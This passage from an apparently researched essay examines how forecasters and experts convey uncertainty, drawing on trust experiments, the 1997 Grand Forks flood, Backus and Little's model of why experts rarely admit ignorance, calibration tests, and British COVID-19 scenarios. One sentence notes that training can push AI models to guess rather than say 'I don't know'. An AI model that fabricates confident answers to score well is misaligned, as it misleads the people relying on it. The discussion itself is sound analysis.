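Everyone in these studies saw a best guess, with or without a range around it, so the studies are a weak test of Hausman's claim that his client needs a point. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) provides a better one. In one of its experiments, 1,200 people read about a fall in British unemployment. Those who saw the figure of 116,000 with a range of 17,000 to 215,000 trusted it about as much as those who saw the figure alone. Trust in the numbers was lower by about a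 third of a standard deviation among people who saw only the range. It was lower by about the same amount among people who saw "116,000 (±99,000)", which gives the same information as the figure with the range.

Across four experiments with 4,249 people, adding a range to a single figure lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in its source. Saying in words that the number was uncertain and might be higher or lower reduced trust more, by 0.55 standard deviations for the number and 0.21 for the source. The researchers also tested a range in a live BBC News article, which put unemployment at 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The 1,531 readers who answered questions noticed the uncertainty, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as readers who saw no range. The range did not affect their mood either. This counts a little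 against the idea that people want a single figure to calm their nerves, although a range around the unemployment rate is not very frightening.

Those experiments were about the present, but *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) included forecasts. In May 2020, the researchers told some of 2,309 people in Britain that about 591 people a day would die of COVID-19 in the coming week. Adding a range of 371 to 1,081 made no significant difference to people's trust in the forecast or the forecasters. In a larger study of 10,519 people in 12 countries, adding a range to the share of older patients who needed hospital care lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. It had no significant effect on trust in the source.

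Some evidence, however, suggests that showing uncertainty can reduce trust. Kerr and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a range for future COVID-19 deaths than after seeing one number. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (2025) reports trials of ways to present evidence on whether wearing glasses protects against COVID-19. In one version, adding the margin of error made Norwegians trust the information less, while the effect on Americans was smaller and not significant. Adding it also made people less likely to say they would wear glasses. Officials who want the public to follow advice, not just understand it, therefore have a reason to leave out the margin of error.

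Small average effects can also hide opposite reactions. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in a set of older studies, 25% to 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. A politician may worry more about the second group. A 2025 review, *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, also suggests that people may respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones, although Gaertig and Simmons found no difference between 75% and 95% ranges. This could be a problem for events that nobody can predict, because an honest range for them is often very wide.

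The experiments suggest that most members of the public accept a point with a range around it, and that some object to a range alone. They do not show how ministers or executives react, since none of the participants had to defend a decision in public. British practice suggests that legislators can work with ranges. The Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts as probability distributions since 1996, and government departments that propose legislation must give a central estimate of its costs and benefits, with upper and lower bounds. Manski, who describes both practices, has no explanation for why London and Washington differ.

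### Simplicity and coordination

A client who understands ranges might still prefer one figure because finding the best plan for one future takes less work than comparing every plan across the whole range. Manski works out when it is safe to plan for only one future.

Measure how well a plan turns out on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *a* be the probability of the future that the planner assumes, and let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be the results, in that future, of the best plan and the second-best plan. The planner picks the best one. Its expected result is at least *a**w*₁, even if it fails completely in every other future. Any other plan has an expected result of at most *a**w*₂ + (1 − *a*), which it would reach only by working perfectly in all the other futures. The most that the planner could gain by considering every future is the difference between the two:

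(1 − *a*) − *a*(*w*₁ − *w*₂)

If this expression is zero or less, no other plan can do better on average than the one the shortcut picks. For example, if the assumed future has a 90% chance, and the best plan for it scores 0.8 against 0.6 for the runner-up, the expression equals −0.08 and the shortcut is safe. If the assumed future has only a 30% chance, the possible gain from another plan is 0.64, and the extra analysis is probably worthwhile. The shortcut is therefore safest when one future is very likely, which is seldom true of the events this report covers.

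Assuming a single future also rules out some sensible plans. An investor who is sure that shares will beat bonds has no reason to hold any bonds, and a government that is sure how a disease spreads has no reason to pay for a study of it.

The last of the three defences Manski examines is that people who must act together need a shared figure. This is convincing where the figure settles who gets what. Congress divides the seats in the House of Representatives according to each state's population. The census counts contain errors, but the states can't each use their own estimate, and a range would not determine how many seats Ohio gets. A CBO employee made a similar argument to Manski about scores, saying that the federal accounts, like all accounts, need one figure.

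But a shared figure doesn't have to look exact. American accounting standards allow estimates as long as the accountant labels them as estimates and explains their limits. Manski suggests that the CBO do something similar by publishing a low score and a high score, with an agreed rule for choosing the official figure between them. For example, the low score could have a 10% chance of being too high, and the high score a 90% chance.

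One objection is that members of Congress are rivals, and more information does not always lead rivals to a better result. If the 2010 score had run from a $100 billion increase in deficits to a $400 billion reduction, opponents could have quoted one end and supporters the other. Manski accepts that better information might not produce better laws, but he knows of no general argument that a single score would produce better ones. Even with a single score in 2010, the two sides still quoted different figures, because Holtz-Eakin supplied another one.

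### The flood at Grand Forks

In April 1997 the Red River flooded Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota. For weeks the National Weather Service had predicted a crest of 49 feet. The river reached 54 feet, and 50,000 people had to leave their homes, according to MPR News' *Flood forecasting improves after 1997 disaster* (2007).

The 49-foot figure began as a projection in late February, when forecasters ran their model of the river with two assumptions about the weather. The model gave a crest of 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell and 49 feet if a normal amount did. The forecasters did not publish a figure for a wet spring. The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology*, part of its review of the flood, explains that the model could not calculate odds. In early April a blizzard hit the region, and the assumption of normal weather no longer held. The forecasters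 also had to estimate how high the river would rise at flows greater than any measured there.

Past outlooks could have given rough odds. The National Weather Service's *Service Delivery*, another part of the review, found that the river had reached or passed the outlook's higher figure in 6 of the 12 years with an outlook. On that record, the river had a roughly even chance of rising above 49 feet.

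Few people in the town read it that way. Roger Pielke, who studies how governments use science, interviewed local decision-makers in May 1997 and later published *Who decides?* (1999) about the flood. Oceanography in the 21st Century's *El Niño Policy Issues* quotes his findings. Some people had taken 47.5 to 49 feet as the range of possible crests, some had taken 49 as exact, and others had taken it as a maximum, as the *Grand Forks Herald* did on 8 April. Among those who allowed for error, estimates of its size ranged from 1 to 6 feet.

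Repetition made the figure seem more certain. The Weather Service gave the same 49 feet in February and March, and kept citing it after the blizzard while it worked out a new forecast. The figure was also reassuring because it was only 0.2 feet above the record set in 1979, in a flood the city had survived. On 14 April the forecasters raised the predicted crest to 50 feet, then kept raising it by half a foot or a foot at a time until it reached 54 on the evening of 18 April. Each time, crews prepared to add one more foot to the emergency levees. By the end it was too late to move people and equipment to protect critical buildings and the higher neighbourhoods.

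It is hard to say how much a range would have helped. Past flood predictions had been off by about 10%, so the range would have been roughly 44 to 54 feet, and the actual crest of 54.35 feet was just above that. But if the town had heard "perhaps 54" in February, it would have had seven weeks to decide whether to build higher or prepare to evacuate, though nobody knows what it would have done.

The forecast also had benefits that a town ignoring forecasts altogether would have missed. The February outlook helped the Army Corps of Engineers obtain $8 million for early flood protection. At all the other forecast points on the river, the crest came within two feet of the outlook.

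Pielke concluded that the Weather Service should not decide how much risk a community takes. It comes close to doing so when it forecasts a single crest and a town builds its flood defenses to match. A single number also lets those who relied on it shift blame to the forecaster. After the flood, some residents blamed the Weather Service for not giving them an accurate warning.

The Weather Service's reviewers also asked forecast users what they wanted instead, and Hausman was right about only some of them. Some wanted one best estimate, some a range, and some a full set of probabilities. Others wanted a range only if it was narrow, or said they would look only at the top of it.

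Forecasters began to stress uncertainty more after the flood, according to MPR News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007). By 2009 the spring outlook included odds, such as a 50% chance that the river would reach 38.6 feet at Fargo (MPR News, *Forecasters project major Red River flooding*, 2009). But Hoss (2013), in *Uncertainty in River Forecasts and Implications for Emergency Management*, found that the daily forecasts for local emergency managers still gave single water levels, although these could be wrong by several feet.

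### The case for an explicit guess

The best argument for demanding a number is that every plan assumes something about the future. A town without a flood forecast still has to choose a height for its levees, and will probably base it on the last big flood. In Grand Forks that would have meant the 1979 record of 48.8 feet, which was no better than the outlook. Stating an assumption as a number lets people check and dispute it, as Holtz-Eakin did with the CBO's figure, when it might otherwise go unnoticed until it fails.

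This argument is strongest when people can easily revise the figure and no single error would be a disaster. A shop that guesses next month's sales can correct its orders a month later. Congress considers many bills, so if the errors in their budget estimates are unrelated and unbiased, they will partly cancel out in the total. The argument is weaker when a plan is hard to reverse, or when people forget that the figure was a guess. An official number can then do more harm than a vague worry, because people stop preparing for anything worse.

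The argument also doesn't show that the explicit guess should be a point forecast. A range is just as explicit, and the best figure for a plan often differs from the forecast, as it did for the baker with his bagels. Suppose each foot of unnecessary levee height costs a town $1 million, and each foot by which the levee falls short costs $99 million. The town should build to the height that the river has only a 1% chance of exceeding. To find that height, it needs the odds of higher crests, which a forecast of 49 feet doesn't include.

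## Why experts rarely say they do not know

An institution that wants an unwarranted number still has to find an expert willing to supply it. Daryl Morey, later a basketball executive, once interviewed for a job at the consulting firm McKinsey. His interviewers told him he was not certain enough in his opinions. When Morey said this was because he wasn't certain, they replied that clients were paying $500,000 a year, so he had to be sure. The economist Steven Levitt said in 2014 that he could count on one hand the times he had heard somebody in a company say "I don't know" in front of their boss to a question they might have been expected to answer.

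Backus and Little offer an explanation in *I Don't Know* (2018; published in the *American Political Science Review* in 2020). Incompetent experts lack answers more often than competent ones do, so admitting ignorance makes an expert look less competent, even when nobody could have answered the question.

### Reputation in a simple model

Suppose a city asks a consultant whether higher bus fares will raise or lower its revenue, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The consultant may or may not be competent, and the question may be unanswerable, perhaps because the city has no data on how passengers respond to prices. A competent consultant learns the answer if the question is answerable, and otherwise learns that it is not. An incompetent consultant learns neither the answer nor whether the question is answerable.

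The consultant knows whether she is competent, but the city doesn't. It hears what she says, perhaps checks something, and revises its estimate of the chance that she is competent. That estimate is her reputation, and in the simplest version of the model she cares only about that.

If half of consultants are competent and a quarter of questions are answerable, then out of 800 consultations, 100 involve a competent consultant who learns the truth, 300 involve a competent consultant who can't learn it, and 400 involve an incompetent consultant. Whether honesty can last depends on whether a consultant without an answer would gain by making one up when everybody else is honest and the city expects honesty.

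If a city never checks its consultants' answers, a consultant who does not know the truth would gain by giving an answer anyway. Suppose there are 800 consultants, of whom 400 are competent, and only 100 of the competent ones know the truth. If the city expects only those 100 to give an answer, it expects the other 700, including 300 competent ones, to say "I don't know". Saying so therefore lowers a consultant's reputation, meaning the city's estimate of the chance that she is competent, from 50% to 43%, while giving an answer raises it to 100%.

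Checking the outcome doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If the city raises its fares and sees what happens to revenue, a consultant who guessed right still gets a reputation of 100%. One who guessed wrong has shown that she didn't know, but 43% of the consultants who don't know are competent, so her reputation falls only to 43%, the same as if she had admitted her ignorance. Guessing therefore gives her an average reputation of 71%. Training can give AI models the same incentive if it rewards right answers and treats "I don't know" as no better than a wrong one.

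When the city checks outcomes, every consultant without an answer guesses. A right answer now gives a consultant a reputation of only 56%, because many right answers are lucky guesses, and a wrong one still gives 43%. The average of about 49% is still better than the 43% for "I don't know", so nobody has a reason to go back to admitting ignorance.

In the model, guessing removes seven-eighths of the value of the consultants' advice, because the city can't tell which 100 of the 800 answers came from somebody who knew. The city chooses a policy on a scale from 0 to 1 and loses the squared distance between its choice and the right one, as in a Brier score. Its average loss is 0.25 with no advice, 0.219 with honest consultants and 0.246 with consultants who guess.

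### What a wrong guess reveals

This result depends on an assumption about what the city can conclude from a wrong guess. If everybody is honest, nobody guesses, so the city has no past guesses to learn from. Backus and Little assume that people who face the same incentives behave the same way. When the city checks only outcomes, a competent consultant with an unanswerable question faces the same odds and rewards as an incompetent one. A wrong guess could equally have come from either, so the city learns that the consultant did not know the answer, but not whether she was incompetent. This solution is called a Markov sequential equilibrium.

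Without the assumption, the city could decide that any consultant who guesses wrong must be incompetent, which would reduce her reputation to zero. A guess would then be worth 50% on average. That is still more than the 43% that "I don't know" is worth in the example, so honesty would still fail. But if 80% of consultants were competent, "I don't know" would be worth 75% and honesty could last.

Dropping the assumption also allows some honesty when the city checks nothing. Suppose competent consultants always tell the truth and incompetent ones guess a quarter of the time. Any statement then leaves the consultant's reputation at 50%, so nobody gains by changing what they say. Backus and Little consider this arrangement fragile, because it needs people with identical incentives to act differently from one another. Even a tiny disadvantage to lying would upset it.

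They object that the city could not justify the harsher belief about wrong guesses, since competent consultants had just as much reason to guess. Real clients may not reason so carefully. A mayor might sack any consultant who is wrong, without working out how many good ones would have been wrong too, and fear of such a mayor could keep some consultants honest. The negative result is most convincing when clients understand that good experts sometimes have no answer.

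### Checking whether the question has an answer

Only a competent consultant can recognise an unanswerable question. The city could use this difference by asking other economists to judge afterwards whether anybody could have answered the question, without checking whether the consultant's answer was correct.

Assume again that everybody is honest. If the question was unanswerable, "I don't know" leaves the consultant's reputation at 50%, because every consultant would have said the same. If it was answerable, her reputation falls to zero, because a competent consultant would have known the answer. Giving an answer raises her reputation to 100% if the question was answerable. If the question was unanswerable, she made the answer up, and the city can treat her as incompetent because a competent consultant would have known that the reviewers would catch her.

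| What the city checks | Who lacks an answer | Reputation after "I don't know" | Average reputation after a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Either type | 43% | 100% |
| The outcome | Either type | 43% | 71% |
| Answerability | Competent | 50% | 0% |
| Answerability | Incompetent | 37.5% on average | 25% |

The incompetent consultant doesn't know what the reviewers will find. She has a three-quarters chance of earning 50% if she says "I don't know" and a one-quarter chance of earning 100% if she guesses. She therefore does better to admit her ignorance, so both types of consultant are now honest.

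Because nobody checks the answer, a consultant who knows that revenue will rise could say that it will fall without hurting her reputation. But Backus and Little show that she will tell the truth if she cares even very slightly about the city's decision.

Write *c* for the share of consultants who are competent and *a* for the share of questions that are answerable. Incompetent consultants are honest if

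(1 − *a*)*c* ≥ *a*, or equivalently *a* ≤ *c*/(1 + *c*)

When half of consultants are competent, the remedy keeps everybody honest as long as no more than one-third of questions are answerable. In the example, one-quarter are. If half were answerable, "I don't know" would be worth 25% to an incompetent consultant and a guess would be worth 50%, so she would guess about half the time. If more than two-thirds were answerable, she would always guess. Competent consultants would stay honest in both cases. Because the share of competent consultants, *c*, can't exceed 1, the remedy never makes everybody honest when more than half of questions are answerable. Checking outcomes as well raises the limit in the example from one-third to one-half.

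Easier questions can therefore lead to worse decisions. When the share of answerable questions rises from one-third to one-half, the city's average loss rises from 0.208 to 0.219. Competent consultants give more real answers, but incompetent ones start to guess, and the harm from those guesses outweighs the benefit of the extra answers.

Backus and Little compare the remedy to peer review in economics, where referees mostly ask whether the data could reveal the quantity a paper estimates. They suggest that companies should have experts manage other experts, because a manager without expertise can judge only results. Reviewers of a forecast could ask whether any method has a record of beating the base rate on similar questions. They could do this as soon as the forecaster answers, even if the event is a century away.

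### When reviewers are wrong

The remedy works less well if reviewers make mistakes. Suppose they misjudge one question in ten, in either direction, and the city knows it. Consultants would then not all stay honest. If they did, anyone who answered a question judged unanswerable would have to be a competent consultant whose question the reviewers had misjudged. The city would trust her, so guessing would be safe.

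When the example includes these errors, incompetent consultants guess about 11% of the time and competent ones remain honest. But a competent consultant who faces an unanswerable question now gains only about 19 percentage points of reputation by saying she does not know, compared with 50 when reviewers are always right. If reviewers misjudge three questions in ten, she gains about 4 points, which a small bonus for a confident answer could outweigh.

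Backus and Little (2020), in *Supplemental Information for “I Don’t Know”*, find that checking whether a question can be answered is enough to produce full honesty only if some questions are truly impossible. If a few experts can answer the hard ones, answering a hard question becomes a sign of talent, and others will answer too to look talented. Also checking the outcome can solve this.

In another version of the model, competence and difficulty vary by degrees, so almost no expert can be sure a question is unanswerable. Honesty is still possible when the client checks both the outcome and the difficulty, but only if enough questions are too hard for any expert. That share must be at least 20% if the two answers are equally likely, and the minimum approaches 50% as one answer becomes nearly certain.

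Reviewers can also share a mistake. Specialists who make their living from long-range forecasts have a reason to believe such forecasts are possible, and they may treat a colleague who admits ignorance as incompetent. An institution that wants candour should look for reviewers who know the methods but don't sell such forecasts.

### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

Even a long record may not show a client whether a forecaster knows anything, if the client checks only her calibration. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass that test, whatever the weather does, by choosing her forecasts partly at random.

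The forecaster needs randomness because any fixed rule can fail, for example if it rains whenever she gives a chance of rain below 50% and stays dry whenever she gives 50% or more. If she picks at random between 49% and 51%, the weather can't depend on which number she picks, provided that it isn't affected by her choice on the same day.

Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof that treats the problem as a game between the forecaster and a "rainmaker" who chooses the weather:

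1. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, which might itself involve chance. She could announce the true chance of rain each day and would be calibrated in the long run.
2. She therefore has a good reply to every strategy the rainmaker could choose.
3. Limit the forecasts to a finite list, such as whole percentages, and the game to a fixed number of days. The minimax theorem now applies. It implies that a player with a good reply to every strategy also has one randomised strategy that does as well against all of them.
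4. By using that strategy, she can be calibrated without knowing what the rainmaker will do.

Hart shows that *N*³ days are enough to guarantee a calibration error of at most 1/*N*. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10 percentage points therefore takes no more than 1,000 days, and guaranteeing at most 5 points takes no more than 8,000.

Her forecasts may still be useless, because the theorem guarantees calibration but not discrimination. A good calibration record alone is therefore not evidence that a forecaster knows anything. A client can detect useless forecasts by comparing her Brier score with a baseline.

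Other tests have the same weakness. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests*, showed that an ignorant forecaster can pass many of the tests that an informed one would be likely to pass. To rule this out, a test must use what the forecaster would predict in circumstances that have not yet arisen. For example, she might have to state on Monday what she will forecast for Thursday both if Wednesday is wet and if it is dry. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing. But the proof that such tests exist doesn't establish how long they take to expose her.

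Comparing forecasters is another defence. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day, while another gives 90% on half of the days and 10% on the rest, and both are calibrated. It rains on 90% of the days when the second forecaster says 90%, so the first forecaster's 50% is far too low on those days. Checking each forecaster's calibration separately for each combination of forecasts shows who knows more. However, this test requires an informed forecaster for comparison, and nobody is informed about an unforecastable event.

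### Accuracy and informativeness

Experts may also avoid saying "I don't know", and even giving wide ranges, because listeners want to learn something. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked people to rank estimates of uncertain quantities. In one case, they told participants that the United Nations had 159 members in 1987. About 90% preferred an estimate of 140–150 to one of 50–300, although only the second contained the true number.

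Yaniv and Foster explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They measure inaccuracy by the distance from the middle of the range to the truth, divided by the width of the range. The result is 1.4 for 140–150 and only 0.06 for 50–300, but people prefer the narrow range because the wide one is so uninformative. The example slightly exaggerates people's tolerance of error, since the middle of the narrow range was also a little closer to the truth, and some participants may have preferred it for that reason.

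People who produce estimates seem to make the same trade-off. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, asked 43 people for 95% ranges on 42 general-knowledge questions. Only 43% of the ranges contained the truth. To reach 95%, the best-calibrated participant would have needed ranges five times as wide, and the median participant 17 times as wide. If an estimate of 25,000–30,000 feet for the height of Mount Everest were made 17 times as wide, its lower limit would be far below sea level.

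Another 44 people answered the same questions as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, with whatever precision felt comfortable. Their ranges were not significantly narrower, so the request for 95% certainty had made little difference. Business experts did no better in an earlier study that Yaniv and Foster describe. Managers gave 90% ranges for quantities in their own industries, and only 38% to 58% of these ranges, depending on the group, contained the correct value.

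When people give ranges that are too narrow, psychologists usually call it overconfidence. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author argue that people may instead be trying to give an answer narrow enough to be useful. Yaniv and Foster's results partly support this. Their participants' ranges were much too narrow to be 95% ranges, but wider ranges went with larger errors, so the participants had some idea of how uncertain they were.

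Experts who are overconfident need feedback on past errors, but those who answer because they want to be helpful may only need permission to say they do not know. *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (2008) found that people who knew little often gave more precise answers than their own confidence justified, even though they were free to be vague. A "don't know" option let them avoid giving such answers. An institution could add this option to its forecasting forms at almost no cost.

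Timing also favours precise answers. As Yaniv and Foster point out, listeners can reward an informative forecast as soon as they hear it, but must wait for the outcome to reward an accurate one. A consultant who forecasts the price of copper twenty years ahead will probably have been paid, and may have retired, before anyone can check the forecast.

An expert with some knowledge can still express uncertainty without losing respect. Participants in Gaertig and Simmons's studies thought less of advisers who sounded unsure, but not of those who gave a range or a probability. This is harder for an expert with no knowledge, whose honest range may be too wide to help, such as 50–300.

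It is sometimes reasonable to take precision as a sign of competence. *Forecast Uncertainty and Forecast Precision* describes earlier research in which stock analysts who forecast company earnings in round numbers tended to be less informed and to put in less effort than those who gave precise figures. But once investors treat precision as a sign of effort, an analyst who has done little work can appear diligent by writing $2.03 instead of $2.00.

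### When candour pays

Some experts do admit ignorance, as the weather officers in Arrow's story did. They may have cared about the decisions that depended on their forecasts. In the model, experts who care enough about the decision are honest even without any checks. In the bus fare example, a consultant is honest if she gives the quality of the city's decision at least 2.3 times as much weight as her reputation, with both measured from 0 to 1. If the city checks outcomes, 1.1 times is enough. Checking outcomes therefore helps with experts who already care a good deal about the decision, but not with those who care only about their reputation.

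Professional norms can also make caution respectable. Backus and Little observe that many academics are careful about what they claim because they worry about their reputations. Their audience is mostly other experts, who can recognise an unsupported claim. The same economist might give a firmer answer to television viewers, who can't tell whether it is supported.

An expert who answers many questions can earn a reputation for candour even among clients who know little about the subject. Suppose a competent consultant is asked 20 questions, correctly answers the five that are answerable and declines the rest. An incompetent consultant could also answer five and decline 15, but if each question had two equally likely outcomes, he would have only a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right by guessing. American weather forecasters have this kind of record for rain because they state their uncertainty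 every day and the public soon sees what happens. A specialist in nuclear war or new pandemics may never have five comparable forecasts to show clients.

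## Scenarios read as predictions: the British pandemic models

An expert who can't forecast an event can still project what would happen under certain assumptions. British epidemiologists gave ministers many such projections during the COVID-19 pandemic. Neil Ferguson, who led the modelling at Imperial College London, distinguished forecasts from scenarios in a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). Forecasts address "what will" questions, such as how many cases there will be next week, while scenarios address "what if" questions, such as how many patients would need intensive care if the government brought in new restrictions next month. Forecasts of an epidemic usually reach only a few weeks ahead, because behaviour and policy change in ways nobody can predict well. Ministers had to plan months ahead, so modellers could offer them only scenarios for most of that period.

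### Report 9

On 16 March 2020, when the world had 6,470 confirmed deaths from COVID-19, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Report 9*, projected what the disease would do to Great Britain and the United States under different policies. They adapted a simulation that they had built for influenza. It placed imaginary people in households, schools and workplaces, using census data, and let the virus spread when they met. These were the main assumptions:

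| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| People each case infects at the start (*R*₀) | 2.4, with other runs from 2.0 to 2.6 |
| Average time from one infection to the next | 6.5 days |
| Infections that lead to a hospital stay | 4.4% |
| Hospital patients who need critical care | 30% |
| Infections that lead to death | 0.9% (95% interval 0.4% to 1.4%) |

In the first scenario, governments did nothing and people did not change their behaviour. The virus would infect 81% of the population and kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, not counting extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals. Ferguson and colleagues called this scenario "unlikely" in the sentence that introduced it.

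The headline figure depends mostly on two of the assumptions. In the simplest textbook model of an epidemic, the share of people who eventually catch the disease, *z*, satisfies

*z* = 1 − *e*^(−*R*₀*z*)

With an *R*₀ of 2.4, *z* is 88%. The simulation, which has more realistic patterns of contact, gives 81%. If 81% of about 65 million people catch the virus and 0.9% of those infected die, the toll is about 470,000, which is close to the published figure.

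By the same arithmetic, a death rate at the bottom of the 95% interval would mean about 230,000 deaths, and one at the top about 790,000. Ferguson and colleagues published totals for different values of *R*₀, from 410,000 to 550,000, but gave no range for their headline figure.

They then compared two strategies. Mitigation would slow the epidemic by isolating people with symptoms, quarantining their households and keeping the over-70s away from others for a few months. Suppression would make infections fall by adding social distancing for everybody and, in some versions, school closures.

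| Response in Great Britain (*R*₀ = 2.4) | Deaths | Peak demand for critical care |
|---|---|---|
| None | 510,000 | More than 30 times capacity |
| Mitigation | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity |
| Suppression, over two years | 8,700 to 98,000 | From a quarter of capacity to about twice capacity |

Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time", although it would require social distancing for at least two-thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived. Three days earlier, the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) had unanimously agreed that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak. Ferguson explained in *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023) that "viable" meant meeting the government's goal of not overwhelming the National Health Service. That goal came from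 ministers, not from the model, and the report left out the economic and ethical costs of both strategies. Someone who weighed those costs differently could have accepted every projection and still rejected the conclusion.

### What people did with the numbers

Before Report 9, officials had treated similar assumptions as a remote possibility. The UK government's *S0029 NPIs summary*, an Imperial paper for SAGE, used an *R*₀ of 2.4 and a death rate of 1%, and described this as the approved "reasonable worst-case scenario". Ferguson thinks the label may have slowed the response. SAGE had adopted his group's death rate estimates as its worst case, and people assume that a worst case probably won't happen. On 10 March he emailed Imperial's modelling to an adviser in Downing Street and was very keen for the Prime Minister to see it, according to *22 November 2023* (2023), a UK Covid-19 Inquiry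 hearing transcript.

Within days, ministers were treating deaths on this scale as a serious prospect. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the Inquiry, found that by mid-March the four UK governments had "clear and compelling advice" that the virus would cause an unacceptable loss of life. She concluded in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* that they then had no choice but to lock down. In the United States, President Trump cited the 2.2 million figure on 29 March and said that keeping deaths to between 100,000 and 200,000 would mean the country had done a very good job.

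Critics compared the projection of 510,000 deaths with the actual toll. By March 2022, about 140,000 people had died with COVID-19 as the underlying cause, as the head of the statistics regulator told MPs in the Science and Technology Committee's *UK science, research and technology capability and influence in global disease outbreaks* (2022). But the projection assumed no response, and the country had locked down repeatedly and vaccinated most adults, so the gap doesn't show that the model was wrong. It also doesn't show how many lives the government saved, because many people would have stayed at home without being told to.

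Other parts of Report 9 were easier to check. Ferguson and colleagues expected a vaccine to take at least 12 to 18 months, and Britain began vaccinating after nine. They predicted that infections would rise again when governments relaxed restrictions, and they did that autumn. This was a fairly safe prediction, since the same had happened in American cities in 1918. Researchers could later check the assumed death rate using surveys of who had caught the virus.

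The speed of the epidemic is more contentious. Thomas House, a modeller at the University of Manchester, has criticised the early estimates of how fast infections were doubling. Ferguson now thinks they doubled every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March, which he says was within the range Report 9 covered. A doubling time of four days instead of five means that infections grow 32-fold over 20 days instead of 16-fold.

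The actual toll of 140,000 deaths exceeded the highest suppression figure, 120,000. But it can't be used to test the suppression figures, because the government never followed any of the modelled policies exactly, and a more transmissible variant emerged in late 2020.

Anyone can also rerun the model with the files in Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon's *CovidSim Report 9*, which have a certificate of reproducibility. The certificate confirms that the code produces the published tables, but it doesn't show whether the assumptions were right.

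The comparisons between policies were probably more reliable than the totals. Ferguson and colleagues found that the relative effects of different measures hardly changed when they varied *R*₀ from 2.0 to 2.6 and the death rate from 0.25% to 1%. The comparisons still depended on guesses about how many people would comply, for example that half of households would follow quarantine rules.

### The Omicron scenarios

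In late November 2021, scientists in South Africa and Botswana identified a new variant, Omicron, which was soon spreading rapidly in Britain. On 15 December SAGE's modelling group, chaired by Graham Medley of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, issued scenarios for the limited restrictions known as Plan B. The scenarios peaked at 600,000 to 2 million infections, 3,000 to 10,000 hospital admissions and 600 to 6,000 deaths a day.

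The government kept roughly to Plan B. Confirmed cases peaked at 212,000 a day and deaths at about 285, according to figures that the MP Aaron Bell put to Medley at the Science and Technology Committee. Judging the modellers by confirmed cases is unfair, since many infected people never took a test. Deaths are a fairer comparison, and they peaked at less than half the bottom of the modelled range.

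The range was wide partly because nobody knew how severe Omicron was. Patients in South Africa seemed less ill than in earlier waves, but most people there had already had the virus or a vaccine, and the population was younger than Britain's. Medley and five colleagues wrote in *SPI-M modellers* (The Spectator Australia, 2021) that it was impossible to tell which scenarios were more likely.

A study from Medley's university assumed that Omicron was as severe as the previous variant, Delta. Analysts at the bank JP Morgan adjusted it for a milder variant and found that COVID-19 patients would fill only a third as many beds as at the January 2021 peak. Some groups did include milder variants, though City A.M.'s *Modellers exclude South Africa data indicating Omicron is milder than Delta variant* treated leaving them out as a decision by the modellers as a whole. Medley told MPs that a University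 of Warwick paper had considered severities from 100% of Delta's down to 20%, and that modelling from 13 December had gone down to 10%.

A milder variant could still have overwhelmed hospitals. If infections double every three days, a variant a quarter as severe as Delta causes the same number of admissions six days later, unless something slows its spread.

The wave did slow, and Medley said that people had cut their contacts around 15 December by about as much as in a lockdown, although the law did not require it. The British models generally assumed that people would carry on as before unless the rules changed. Omicron also took less time to pass from one person to the next than the modellers had assumed, so each case infected fewer people than they had inferred from its rapid growth.

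Danish modellers, by contrast, had built voluntary changes in behaviour into their models that autumn. Their scenario in which Omicron was half as severe as Delta fitted the course of the epidemic fairly well. Camilla Holten-Møller, who led the Danish group, was reluctant to say why it had done better than the British. The Danish models also contained detailed information about boosters and school holidays, so behaviour may not fully explain the difference.

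Raghib Ali, a doctor and epidemiologist at Cambridge, noticed that the outcome was close to what British modellers had projected for a near-full lockdown. This suggests that their models estimated the effect of fewer contacts reasonably well but underestimated how many contacts people would give up voluntarily. The scenarios may have helped to frighten people into staying at home, as Bell suggested and Ali accepted. If so, publishing the projections helped to make them wrong.

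### How a commission shapes a number

On 18 December Fraser Nelson, then editor of *The Spectator*, asked Medley on Twitter why the modellers had not presented a scenario in which Omicron was mild and no further restrictions were needed. According to Nelson's account, *My Twitter conversation with the chairman of the Sage Covid modelling committee*, Medley replied, "We generally model what we are asked to model." He added that decision-makers were generally interested only in situations where they had a decision to make.

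This way of choosing scenarios can raise the numbers without anybody exaggerating. If nine equally likely scenarios have peaks of 100, 200, 300, 500, 800, 1,200, 2,000, 3,500 and 6,000 deaths a day, the middle one is 800. If ministers would consider new restrictions only above 600, and modellers show them only the scenarios that might call for a decision, the range becomes 800 to 6,000 and the middle one becomes 2,000. Each projection is as sound as before, but a reader shown only these five will expect a much worse epidemic.

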